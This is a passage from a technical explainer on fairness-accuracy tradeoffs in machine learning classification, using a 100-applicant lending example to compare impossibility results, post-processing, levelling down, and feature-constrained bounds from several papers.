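The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.25 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so if the groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, group 1's false positive rate must be four times group 0's. Chouldechova used a relation of this kind to explain the COMPAS dispute. Kim and colleagues restate her result and list the exceptions. Equalized odds and predictive parity can hold together only if the classifier has no true positives, it has no false positives, or the groups have equal base rates.

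A classifier can avoid false positives without predicting perfectly. A lender that approves half the repayers in each group and no defaulters satisfies both definitions but makes 19 mistakes. Predictive parity can also hold alongside demographic parity. If the lender approves only 8 repayers in group 0 and 12 in group 1, both groups have a selection rate of 20% and a precision of 100%. The lender then makes 18 mistakes, the fewest possible under these two definitions. Sufficiency still fails, because nobody refused in group 0 would have repaid, while 18 of the 48 people refused in group 1 would have.

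Finding such optima is harder than for the other definitions. The condition TP₁ × FP₀ = TP₀ × FP₁ is quadratic, and the set of tables that satisfy it isn't convex. Consider two classifiers for the 100 applicants:

| | Group 0: repay, default | Group 1: repay, default | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A approves | 8, 0 | 10, 0 | 100% in both |
| Classifier B approves | 4, 4 | 30, 30 | 50% in both |
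| A coin toss between them approves | 6, 2 | 20, 15 | 75% and 57% |

Both A and B satisfy predictive parity, but their blend does not. A solver that improves its answer in small steps can therefore stop at a table that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

With two possible predictions, fixing the common precision π in advance turns the condition into a linear equation, (1 − π)TPₐ = π·FPₐ, for each group. One can then solve a linear program for each value of π on a fine grid and keep the best answer. To allow a tolerance ε, one requires both precisions to lie between π and π + ε.

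The grid becomes useless when there are many score values, because each value needs its own π. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, divide a model's scores into 50 bins and choose probabilities for moving people between bins, changing the scores as little as possible. Each bin must contain nearly the same fraction of each group's members, and likewise of each group's positives and of each group's negatives. The proportion of positives within each bin must also be nearly equal across groups.

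To handle the products of unknowns, Hsu and his co-authors write the numbers being multiplied in binary, to a chosen precision. Linear inequalities can represent a product of binary digits, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Solvers for such programs divide the possible answers into regions and rule out those that can't contain the best one. They also compute a limit on how good any answer could be, which shows how much, at most, the best answer found so far could be improved.

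They tested this on random forest scores from eight datasets, with a tolerance of 0.03 in each bin, ten runs per dataset and ten minutes per run. The gap between the best answer found and the computed limit averaged between 1.7% and 17.1%, depending on the dataset, so the runs produced good solutions but didn't prove them optimal. A standard solver that looks for local optima left gaps of 2.6% to 79.7%, and often failed to converge on two of the datasets.

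Hsu and his co-authors also tested the program on six census prediction tasks, setting it to halve each violation and measuring the results on new data. AUC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, fell by less than 0.001 on every task, and all three kinds of violation shrank. For predicting health insurance coverage, the average worst-bin violation fell from 0.060 to 0.032 for demographic parity, from 0.068 to 0.058 for equalized odds and from 0.373 to 0.205 for predictive parity.

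Hsu and colleagues say that they avoid the strict impossibility because their conditions use the number of positives in each bin, not the numerical scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because a group's base rate is the sum, over all bins, of the share of its members in the bin times the proportion of positives there. If the share and the proportion were both exactly equal across groups in every bin, the base rates would be equal too.

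The tolerance of 3 percentage points per bin matters more. It is loose, because with 50 bins the average bin holds only 2% of people. Two groups could meet the demographic parity condition in every bin and still differ by 75 points in the share of members above some cutoff. The predictive parity violations also remained large, at 12 to 21 points in the worst bin on the six tasks. The experiment shows that several gaps can shrink together with little loss of accuracy, which is a much weaker result than meeting all three definitions.

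### Partial information decomposition

The impossibility theorems concern definitions that hold exactly. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, study how the gaps constrain one another when none of them is zero. They measure each gap by mutual information, written I:

- independence gap: I(A; Ŷ), what the prediction reveals about the group
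- separation gap: I(A; Ŷ | Y), what the prediction reveals about the group once the label is known
- sufficiency gap: I(A; Y | Ŷ), what the label reveals about the group once the prediction is known

They call the last one the predictive parity gap, but it covers refused applicants as well as approved ones. The chain rule for mutual information links all three:

I(A; Ŷ) + I(A; Y | Ŷ) = I(A; Y) + I(A; Ŷ | Y)

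Each side is the information about the group in the label and prediction together. The term I(A; Y) depends only on the fixed marginals, so no classifier can change it. For the 100 applicants, it is 0.0693 bits. The independence and sufficiency gaps therefore add up to at least 0.0693 bits, and at least one of them is above zero. If either independence or sufficiency holds, the gap for the other exceeds the separation gap by exactly 0.0693 bits. If separation holds, the other two gaps add up to exactly 0.0693 bits, so reducing one increases the other.

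Hamman and Dutta prove these relations with partial information decomposition, although the chain rule is enough. What the decomposition adds is an account of which parts of the gaps overlap. It splits the total information about the group into four parts, none of them negative:

- redundant information, which either the label or the prediction provides
- information unique to the prediction
- information unique to the label
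- synergistic information, which appears only when one knows both

The independence gap is the redundant part plus the part unique to the prediction. The separation gap is the part unique to the prediction plus the synergy. The sufficiency gap is the part unique to the label plus the synergy.

Defining these parts takes one more assumption. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, defined unique information by an optimisation of the same kind as the marginals-only program. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) traces the idea to game theory: someone who sees only one variable, and claims to have unique information, must be able to prove it. The amount should therefore depend only on how each variable relates to the group, and not on how the two variables relate to each other. Conditional mutual information does depend on the latter,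 so the definition takes its minimum:

Uni(A : Ŷ | Y) = min I_Q(A; Ŷ | Y)

over all joint distributions Q that keep the true distribution of group and prediction and the true distribution of group and label. The other three parts then follow by subtraction.

For the example classifier with 85% accuracy, the search keeps the 10 approvals in group 0 and 33 in group 1 but can change who gets them. At the minimum, all 8 repayers in group 0 and all 30 in group 1 get loans, and the remaining approvals go to 2 defaulters in group 0 and 3 in group 1. True positive rates are now equal, and false positive rates differ only slightly, at 6.25% and 10%. The information left is 0.0021 bits, the amount unique to the prediction.

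The table gives all four parts for several classifiers, in thousandths of a bit:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Redundant | Unique to prediction | Synergy | Unique to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 69.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example classifier | 85% | 63.5 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Most accurate at demographic parity | 88% | 0 | 0 | 134.1 | 69.3 |
| Refuse everyone | 62% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69.3 |

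The redundant part and the part unique to the label add up to 69.3 in every row. The third row illustrates synergy. Half of each group gets a loan, so the prediction alone gives no information about the group. But every approved defaulter belongs to group 0, so the prediction and label together give a lot. The most accurate way to reach demographic parity makes the separation gap more than ten times as large as the example classifier's.

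Hamman and Dutta trained neural networks on Adult with penalties for different combinations of gaps. In every case, the label carried 0.037 bits of information about sex. With a penalty for demographic parity alone, 0.012 bits were redundant and 0.024 were unique to the label. With penalties for all three gaps, the whole 0.037 bits became unique to the label and the other parts fell to zero. A network that refused everyone would produce the same pattern, and their results table doesn't include accuracies, which would show whether the trained network still made useful predictions.

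Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, trained models with similar penalties on three datasets. Penalising the independence gap also reduced the separation gap, and vice versa. Penalising the sufficiency gap did not reduce the separation gap, nor did penalising the separation gap reduce the sufficiency gap. Independence and separation have some room to improve together because their gaps share a component, the information unique to the prediction. But joint improvement isn't guaranteed. In the third row of the table, a lender that pursues only accuracy and demographic parity has a reason to make separation worse.

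## How fair can an existing model be made without retraining it?

The programs so far fixed only the numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group, so they allowed perfect prediction. A lender that has bought a model can't assume this and can change only how it uses the model's output, for example by refusing some of the applicants the model approves. Researchers call this post-processing. Hardt and colleagues showed that the best post-processing is the solution to another small linear program.

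### The parallelogram of reachable rates

Suppose the lender sees only the model's yes-or-no output and the applicant's group. Any rule it adopts then comes down to two probabilities per group: u, the chance of approving someone after a yes, and v, the chance of approving someone after a no. If the model has true positive rate T and false positive rate F in a group, the rule's own rates are

t = uT + v(1 − T)

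f = uF + v(1 − F)

With f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis, refusing everyone gives the point (0, 0) and approving everyone gives (1, 1). Following the model gives (F, T), and doing the opposite gives (1 − F, 1 − T). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Randomly mixing the four rules can produce any point in the parallelogram, and no rule based on the model's output can produce a point outside it.

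Take a new model for the 100 applicants, with true and false positive rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in group 0 and 0.8 and 0.2 in group 1. On average it produces these counts:

| | Repay, approved | Repay, refused | Default, approved | Default, refused | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 22.4 | 12 |
| Group 1 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 12 |

The model's error is 0.24. Since the table says who receives a yes and who receives a no, the number of mistakes under any rule is

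38 + 4u₀ + 20v₀ − 18u₁ + 18v₁

The 38 is the number of mistakes if the lender refuses everyone. Following the model's approvals in group 0 adds 9.6 loans to defaulters but avoids refusing 5.6 repayers, for a net increase of 4 mistakes. The other coefficients are calculated the same way.

### Solving the program

With no fairness requirement, the lender sets u₁ to 1 and the other three probabilities to 0. It therefore refuses everyone in group 0 and makes 20 mistakes, an error of 0.20. Among the group 0 applicants the model approves, defaulters outnumber repayers, so refusing them all improves accuracy.

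Equalized odds requires both rates to match:

0.7u₀ + 0.3v₀ = 0.8u₁ + 0.2v₁

0.3u₀ + 0.7v₀ = 0.2u₁ + 0.8v₁

Adding the equations gives u₀ + v₀ = u₁ + v₁, and subtracting them gives 0.4(u₀ − v₀) = 0.6(u₁ − v₁). Using the second result to eliminate group 1 from the count of mistakes leaves 38 − 8u₀ + 32v₀, which is smallest at u₀ = 1 and v₀ = 0. The two results then give u₁ = 5/6 and v₁ = 1/6. The lender follows the model in group 0 and reverses one in six of its outputs in group 1, chosen at random, which gives an error of 0.30.

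To reach demographic parity, the lender can start from the rule with 20 mistakes, which selects nobody in group 0 and 50% of group 1. Raising group 0's selection rate adds about 0.11 mistakes per percentage point up to 38%, by which point the lender has accepted all of the model's approvals. Beyond that, the lender has to approve people the model refused, which adds about 0.32 mistakes per point. Lowering group 1's rate would add 0.36 per point, so the plan with the fewest mistakes raises group 0's rate all the way to 50%. The total is then 27.9 mistakes, an error of about 0.279.

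| Requirement | Error | Rule in group 0 | Rule in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Refuse everyone | Follow the model |
| Equal opportunity | 0.263 | Follow the model | Refuse one in eight of the model's approvals |
| Demographic parity | 0.279 | Also approve 6 in 31 of the model's refusals | Follow the model |
| Equalized odds | 0.30 | Follow the model | Reverse one in six outputs |

When only the marginals were fixed, equalized odds added no mistakes and demographic parity added 12. With this model, equalized odds adds more mistakes than demographic parity. The demographic parity solution is also fragile, because 0.32 and 0.36 are close. If an approved defaulter costs the lender 10% more than a refused repayer, the cheapest plan approves 38% of each group, and group 1 loses loans instead.

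*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that there can be more than one best rule. For example, if a model is no better than chance in one group, and half of all applicants would repay, then approving everyone and refusing everyone both satisfy equalized odds and are equally accurate.

### Scores and tolerances

Many models also output a score, and the lender can choose a different cutoff for each group. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cutoff. Hardt and colleagues show that the lender can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve, after straight lines are drawn across any dents in the curve. The lender reaches a point on such a line by choosing at random between two cutoffs. Equalized odds requires one point that lies in every group's region. Equal opportunity requires only equal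 true positive rates, so one fixed cutoff per group is enough when the curves are continuous.

Using a model's scores can make the loss of accuracy from fairness much smaller. Suppose a stricter cutoff gives true and false positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1 in group 0, and 0.6 and 0.1 in group 1. The best pair of rates both groups can reach is now group 0's pair at the stricter cutoff, and the error under equalized odds falls from 0.30 to 0.252.

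Allowing a small gap also helps. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a linear program for this case. Each group gets its own point inside its own region, and the program limits the difference between any two groups' points, in either rate, to a tolerance r. For the yes-or-no model above, the solutions are:

| Permitted gap in each rate | Least error |
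|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 points | 0.27 |
| 10 points | 0.24 |
| 45 points | 0.22 |
| 80 points | 0.20 |

The unadjusted model is the solution at 10 points. Closing those last 10 points costs more accuracy than the previous 70 did.

A tolerance can also remove the need to randomise decisions. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a 5-point gap was enough to give every group a fixed cutoff. This matters because people dislike decisions made at random. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) studies a method that equalises a weighted error rate while preserving calibration, by withholding the model's predictions for randomly chosen people. The paper proves that the method is optimal but calls it unsatisfactory, because most practitioners would object to such randomness in health care or criminal justice.

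### Levelling down

In the worked example, equalized odds changes nothing for group 0. Group 0's parallelogram lies entirely inside group 1's, so the most accurate point the two share is the one group 0 already has. In group 1 the lender reverses ten decisions, on average five approvals and five refusals. Eight of the ten original decisions were correct, so group 1's error rate rises from 20% to 30%. The group receives the same number of loans as before, but more of them go to people who will default.

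Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that it is rarely justified in machine learning. The paper imagines a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers first flag more Black patients as high-risk, until any further change would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it only by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient. The paper compares this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them.

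Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult data with slightly larger models. Enforcing equal true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. They concede that these results don't show whether the men's loss was necessary for the women's gain, and they criticise the field for usually reporting only the gap between groups, which doesn't show who was made worse off. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make its ad delivery more even. The system improved the agreed metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

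Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds as an incentive to improve predictions. The rule shifts the burden of poor predictions from the badly served group to the lender, who can reduce it by predicting better. In the example, suppose better data would improve the model's rates in group 0 to 0.8 and 0.2. Without a fairness rule, the lender makes 20 mistakes either way, so it has no reason to pay for the data. Under equalized odds, the data would reduce its mistakes from 30 to 20. This defence is weak where nobody can improve the predictions. Until the predictions improve, repayers in group 1 also bear part of the burden, because the lender refuses nine of them instead of six.

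Whether equalized odds helps group 0 depends on what the lender would do without it. A lender that cares only about accuracy would refuse everyone in group 0, whereas equalized odds gives loans to 5.6 of the group's 8 repayers. A weaker rule, requiring the lender to approve at least 70% of repayers in each group, helps group 0's repayers just as much. The most accurate way to meet it is to follow the model for everyone. Group 1's repayers then do better than under equalized odds, and the lender makes 24 mistakes instead of 30.

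Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates of this kind, and the fairness toolkit described in *OxonFair* (2024) offers them as an option. Minimum rates leave the 10-point gap in place, which is an objection for anyone who thinks the gap itself is unjust. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement and adding a baseline that each group may not fall below. For equal opportunity with a baseline of 80%, the lender would have to approve a third of the people in group 0 whom the model refused. It would then make 30.7 mistakes, compared with 26.3 when it levels group 1 down. Equalized odds can't be combined with this baseline, because group 0 can't reach a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% with this model.

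Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases, such as taking money from privileged men's college sports programmes when a college can't afford to fund every programme at that level. That argument applies only when one group gives up a scarce good that another can use. A correct cancer prediction isn't scarce. Loans can be scarce, but in the example group 1 receives as many as before, so its losses free no money for group 0.

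### Kim and colleagues' model-specific frontier

In 2020, Kim and colleagues added the parallelograms as constraints to their least-squares program for equalized odds, so it considers only tensors that keep each group's rates inside that group's parallelogram. As the fairness weight λ grows, the solution approaches Hardt and colleagues' exact solution. The probabilities u and v, which Kim and colleagues call mixing rates, can be computed from the chosen tensor.

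They computed the resulting frontier for classifiers on the Adult dataset and compared it with three fairness methods, one applied before training, one during and one after. The method applied before training had the best trade-off, while the other two began losing accuracy sooner as the fairness gap shrank. From this comparison, they concluded that accuracy suffers only at fairness gaps below 0.01.

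The 0.01 threshold may not mean one percentage point. If the fairness axis shows squared and rescaled values, as the paper's definition implies, a 20-point difference in false positive rates comes to about 0.0007 at the base rates in the Adult dataset. Nearly every useful classifier would then have a gap below 0.01 before any adjustment, and the finding would mean little. If the axis instead shows plain differences in rates, the finding is strong, but it still applies only to the classifiers the paper started from.

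They also report that their solutions were more accurate and had smaller gaps than those of Hardt and colleagues' method. On the data used to compute it, the exact solution has a gap of zero, the smallest possible. So the two sets of solutions must differ in some other way, such as the data used to fit or test them.

### A later convex program

In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, a peer-reviewed ICLR paper, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) criticise the 2020 frontier on two grounds. The frontier ignores scores, so a lender that can move the cutoffs may do better than the supposed limit. It also takes the parallelograms from test data. A model's rates differ somewhat between training and test data, so a point that looks reachable on one may not be reachable on the other.

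Their experiments on Adult show how much this matters. The last column is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and all figures are averages over three runs on test data.

| Method | Accuracy | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, unadjusted | 85.2% | 20.7 points |
| Random flipping, Kim and colleagues | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| Random flipping, Hardt and colleagues | 82.1% | 10.8 points |
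| Separate cutoffs for each group | 82.1% | 3.0 points |
| Last layer retrained, Chai and colleagues | 83.5% | 3.1 points |

Hardt and colleagues' method aims for a gap of zero and ended up more than 10 points away from it on new data.

Chai and colleagues propose a different frontier. Their unknowns are each group's true positive and true negative rates, which they call the confusion vector. They maximise accuracy under a limit on the sum of the gaps, which is a convex problem. To keep the answer realistic, they also cap overall accuracy at that of an ordinary trained network, and accuracy within each group at that of the better of two networks, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone. Here "model-specific" covers every way of training a given type of network, as well as adjustments to one finished model.

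The resulting frontier for equalized odds is almost flat on Adult and on two other datasets. Chai and colleagues conclude that equalized odds and accuracy don't inherently conflict. The worked example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose the accuracy limits are the existing model's own figures: 70% in group 0, 80% in group 1 and 76% overall. At a gap of zero, both groups have the same true positive rate t and true negative rate n, and no accuracy is lost if

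0.2t + 0.8n = 0.7

0.5t + 0.5n = 0.8

The two equations for t and n have a solution whenever base rates differ, and the frontier is flat if both values fall between 0 and 1. Here the solution is t = 0.967 and n = 0.633, so the program gives an error of 24% at every tolerance. But those rates lie outside both parallelograms, and the real model can't satisfy equalized odds with an error below 30%. A flat frontier therefore shows only that limits on accuracy alone don't rule out equalized odds, not that any network can produce the required rates. The retrained network was still 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the unadjusted one.

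### Post-processing compared with retraining

Despite its restrictions, post-processing can work as well as training a fair model from scratch. Cruz and Hardt compared the two approaches using 11,000 models. Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census data, with four racial groups and 1,000 models per task, trained using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. For each task, they took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted only its group cutoffs. At every level of equalized-odds violation, this adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

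Unprocessing allows an even comparison between models by reversing the adjustment in those that are already fair and choosing new cutoffs for accuracy alone. The resulting accuracy shows how good a model's scores are. If a fair model is very accurate after unprocessing, better scores may explain its success, and the lender can post-process those scores too. On three of the five tasks, the model with the best scores came from a fairness method.

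Hardt and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this result. If a lender's score is close to the best possible score, post-processing it to satisfy equalized odds gives an error close to the best achievable. The excess error is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates, at any cutoff in any group. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, from which good scores are harder to get than from tables of census data.

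*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found in experiments that methods that build fairness into training could reach higher accuracy than post-processing, but in most cases could not get fairness gaps as small, especially with more than two labels. The paper attributes post-processing's smaller gaps to ease of optimisation, since a solver can find the exact optimum of a post-processing problem.

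## What can any model achieve with a given set of features?

Post-processing starts from a finished model. A lender that trains a new model has more freedom, but it still knows only certain facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history, and those facts rarely determine who will repay.

The marginals-only program of Kim and colleagues does not include this limit. Its prediction table has one row for repayers and one for defaulters in each of the two groups, and the program allows any approval rate in each row. But if the features are unrelated to group and label, as in the extreme case that Wang and colleagues describe, all four rows must be identical. If the lender knows only the group, the rows may differ between groups, but repayers and defaulters in the same group still have identical rows.

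### The feature-constrained program

Let x stand for one combination of feature values, and h(x) for the probability that the classifier approves a person with that combination. Any classifier that uses only these features, however complicated, comes down to a choice of h(x) for every x. The approval rate among people in group a with label y is then

r(a, y) = Σₓ P(x | a, y) h(x)

so r(a, 1) is the group's true positive rate and r(a, 0) its false positive rate. The feature-constrained program is:

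maximise Σₐ [ P(a, 1) r(a, 1) + P(a, 0) (1 − r(a, 0)) ]

subject to the equation for r(a, y), with 0 ≤ h(x) ≤ 1 for every x

and a limit on unfairness

P(a, y) is the share of the population in group a with label y. This program differs from the marginals-only program only in requiring the rates to come from some h. If there are finitely many combinations of features, it is still a linear program for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

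The existing model for the 100 applicants gives a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the lender's only features are the applicant's group and that model's yes or no, which makes four combinations. The last column is the soft label, the probability that a person's label is positive given their features.

| Group and model's output | Repay | Default | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, yes | 5.6 | 9.6 | 0.368 |
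| Group 0, no | 2.4 | 22.4 | 0.097 |
| Group 1, yes | 24 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Group 1, no | 6 | 24 | 0.2 |

The four values of h(x) are the probabilities u and v from post-processing, so the program gives the same answers, with errors ranging from 20% without a fairness rule to 30% under equalized odds. Post-processing is the feature-constrained program for a lender that keeps only the group and the model's output as features.

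Real lenders have more features, and the program grows quickly with each one. Twenty yes-or-no features make over a million combinations, and a continuous feature such as income makes infinitely many. Wang and colleagues therefore drop h and search over the prediction table itself. For two groups and two labels, the problem then has eight unknowns and 14 linear constraints. The table must also belong to the feasible set, which contains every table that some classifier using the features can produce. This set is convex because a lender can choose at random between two classifiers. The hard part is checking whether a table belongs to the set without listing every x.

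### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell solved a more general version of this problem in the early 1950s. He defined an experiment as any observation whose probabilities depend on a hidden state. Here the hidden state is the kind of applicant, and the features and the prediction are both experiments. Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who sees the result of the first can achieve anything that a person who sees the result of the second can.

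He proved that two other conditions are equivalent to this one:

- A random process that never looks at the hidden state can turn the more informative observation into the less informative one.
- Take any convex function of the probabilities that an observer assigns to the hidden states. Its average is at least as high for the observer who sees the more informative experiment.

A classifier is a random process of this kind, since it turns features into a prediction without seeing the label. A prediction table is therefore feasible exactly when the features are more informative than the prediction. The condition about convex functions tests this without involving h(x). Such functions have higher averages for observers who are often close to certain, and someone who sees the features is, on average, at least as certain as someone who sees only a prediction made from them.

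Mutual information gives a weaker test. A prediction can't contain more information about the kind of applicant than the features do, but some tables meet that condition for every possible mix of applicants and are still outside the feasible set.

### The feasible set as a collection of bets

Wang and colleagues turn the condition about convex functions into a family of inequalities. It is enough to check functions that are the maximum of finitely many linear ones, and these have a natural reading as bets. Suppose a player may choose one of k bets on each applicant. Bet i pays bᵢ(a, y), an amount between −1 and 1, if the applicant belongs to group a and has label y. A player who sees only the prediction picks the best bet for approved applicants and the best bet for refused ones. A player who sees the features picks the best bet for each x. This second player could always run the classifier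 and copy the other's choices, so a feasible table must satisfy

Σ_ŷ maxᵢ Σ bᵢ(a, y) P(a, y) P(ŷ | a, y) ≤ E[ maxᵢ Σ bᵢ(a, y) P(a, y | X) ]

The inner sums run over the four kinds of applicant, and E is the average over everyone's features. The theorem also establishes the harder converse, that any table satisfying the inequality for every k and every set of bets is feasible.

For yes-or-no predictions the family is simpler than it looks. A player who sees only "approved" or "refused" uses at most two bets, and removing the unused ones can only lower the right-hand side, so pairs of bets are enough. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the number of bets needed is the number of groups times the number of labels, which is four here, and they treat the general case as open. The argument about unused bets shows that the number of labels is already enough. Subtracting one bet's payoffs from the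 other's then leaves a single bet, with payoffs d(a, y), and the option not to play:

Σ d(a, y) P(a, y) r(a, y) ≤ E[ max(0, Σ d(a, y) P(a, y | X)) ]

The left-hand side is the profit from taking the bet on exactly the approved applicants, and the right-hand side is the most profit that anyone who sees the features can make.

Three bets are enough to find the best accuracy that the lender with four feature combinations can achieve under equalized odds. If only the marginals are fixed, the best table is the one in which every prediction is correct.

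The simplest bet pays 1 for a repayer and −1 for a defaulter. A player who sees the features makes money only on group 1's "yes" applicants, of whom 24 repay and 6 default, for a profit of 18. So in any feasible table, approved repayers can outnumber approved defaulters by at most 18. Refusing everyone is right 62 times out of 100, and approving some applicants can add at most 18 correct decisions, so accuracy can't exceed 80%. This limit rules out perfect prediction and matches the Bayes error of 20%.

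A table with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups still passes, but it is impossible. This can be shown with a bet on group 0 alone that wins 1 for each repayer and loses 7/12 for each defaulter. Someone who sees only the features cannot profit from this bet, because it breaks even on the "yes" applicants (5.6 − 9.6 × 7/12 = 0) and loses money on the others. But the table approves 6.4 repayers and 6.4 defaulters in group 0, so betting on its approved applicants would earn 6.4 − 6.4 × 7/12 ≈ 2.7.

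With that inequality added, the best table approves every repayer and 43% of defaulters in both groups, and accuracy falls to 73.4%. The features cannot produce this table either. A bet on group 0 that pays 1 for each approved repayer and −3/28 for each approved defaulter would return 6.5 under this table, but the features allow at most 4.6.

| Inequalities in force | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
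|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Bet on everyone, 1 against −1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Also group 0, 1 against −7/12 | 100% | 43% | 73.4% |
| Also group 0, 1 against −3/28 | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The last table is feasible, because it is the post-processing solution. The search is over, and 70% is the exact answer.

### The algorithm

There are infinitely many possible bets, so no program can include them all. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues adds them as needed, much like the hand calculation:

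1. Solve a convex program for the most accurate table that meets the fairness limit and all the inequalities collected so far.
2. Search for the set of bets whose inequality this table violates most. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add that inequality and return to step 1.

The first round has no inequalities, so it is the marginals-only program. The search in step 2 minimises the difference between two convex functions. This is a harder kind of problem than a convex program, and a solver can miss the worst violation.

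Every inequality holds for every feasible table, so the permitted set always contains the whole feasible set. Each round therefore gives an upper bound on what any classifier can achieve, and this bound never rises from one round to the next. Missing a violation, using too few bets or stopping too soon can make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of bets, the tables either reach an optimum or approach one as the rounds continue. The proof gives no bound on how close they get after a given number of rounds. Their experiments used six bets and 20 rounds. The proof also requires correct values for P(a, y | X), the chance that a person with given features is of each kind. In practice, these values come from a trained model. If that model fails to capture some of the information in the features, the right-hand sides come out too low, and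 the algorithm can exclude tables that a better model could reach.

### Reading the marginals-only frontier relative to the Bayes error

Kim and colleagues were aware that the marginals-only frontier is too generous, and recommended measuring it from the Bayes error instead of from zero. On that reading, if the program gives a minimum error of 12%, a fairness rule costs 12 points on top of the error that remains without it. The lender with four feature combinations has a Bayes error of 20%, so the advice is easy to check:

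| Requirement | Marginals-only minimum | Bayes error plus that minimum | True minimum | True added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 0% | 20% | 26.3% | 6.3 points |
| Demographic parity | 12% | 32% | 27.9% | 7.9 points |
| Equalized odds | 0% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The reading underestimates the loss under equalized odds and overestimates it under demographic parity, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It also ranks the three definitions incorrectly, since equalized odds causes the largest loss for this lender.

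The figure for demographic parity contains two errors in opposite directions. The marginals-only program starts from a gap of 30 points, the difference in base rates, and needs 12 extra approvals to close it. This lender's most accurate classifier approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1, so it starts from a gap of 50 points and needs 20. But each of the 12 approvals goes to someone certain to default and adds a full mistake, while most of the 20 go to applicants with a soft label of 0.368, and each of those adds only 0.632 − 0.368 = 0.26 mistakes on average. With other soft labels, the larger number of approvals could outweigh the smaller number of mistakes per approval.

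The larger of the two minimum errors is still a valid lower bound on the total error of any classifier that meets the rule, because no classifier can do better than the Bayes error and none that meets the rule can do better than the marginals-only minimum. For demographic parity this bound is 20%, well below the true minimum of 27.9%.

### Group-specific cutoffs

When the fairness rule is demographic parity or equal opportunity and the classifier may use group membership, the best classifier approves everyone whose soft label is above their group's cutoff. This follows from duality, which replaces the fairness limit with a penalty in the objective.

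If a person's soft label is η, refusing them is a mistake with probability η and approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − η. Approving them rather than refusing them therefore changes the expected error by 1 − 2η. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves when η is above 1/2.

Now suppose group 1 has the higher selection rate, and charge the lender λ for each unit of the gap. Its total cost is

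error + λ (selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 0)

With w₀ and w₁ for the groups' shares of the population, approving a person in group 1 adds λ/w₁ to the charge, and approving a person in group 0 subtracts λ/w₀. The lender can now decide each case separately, by approving whenever approval lowers the total cost:

group 1: approve if η > 1/2 + λ/(2w₁)

group 0: approve if η > 1/2 − λ/(2w₀)

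If λ is chosen so that the resulting gap equals the permitted ε, no other classifier with a gap of ε or less can be more accurate. A more accurate one would have a lower error and no larger a penalty for its gap, so the sum of the two would be lower, but the cutoffs already minimise that sum.

For equal opportunity the charge applies to the gap in true positive rates. Approving a person with soft label η adds, on average, only η of an approved repayer. With m₀ and m₁ for the population shares of repayers in each group (0.08 and 0.30 here), the charge is λη/m₁ in group 1, and the same reasoning gives

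group 1: approve if η > 1/(2 − λ/m₁)

group 0: approve if η > 1/(2 + λ/m₀)

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves a more general theorem that covers any fairness gap that is a weighted sum of approvals. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* takes its cutoffs from that theorem. It also shows that, when group 1 has the higher rate, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share (0.6 here) for demographic parity, or the larger of m₀ and m₁ (0.30 here) for equal opportunity.

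For the lender with four feature combinations, exact fairness gives these values:

| Requirement | λ | Cutoff in group 0 | Cutoff in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.225 | 0.208 | 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | 0.323 | 0.097 | 0.769 |

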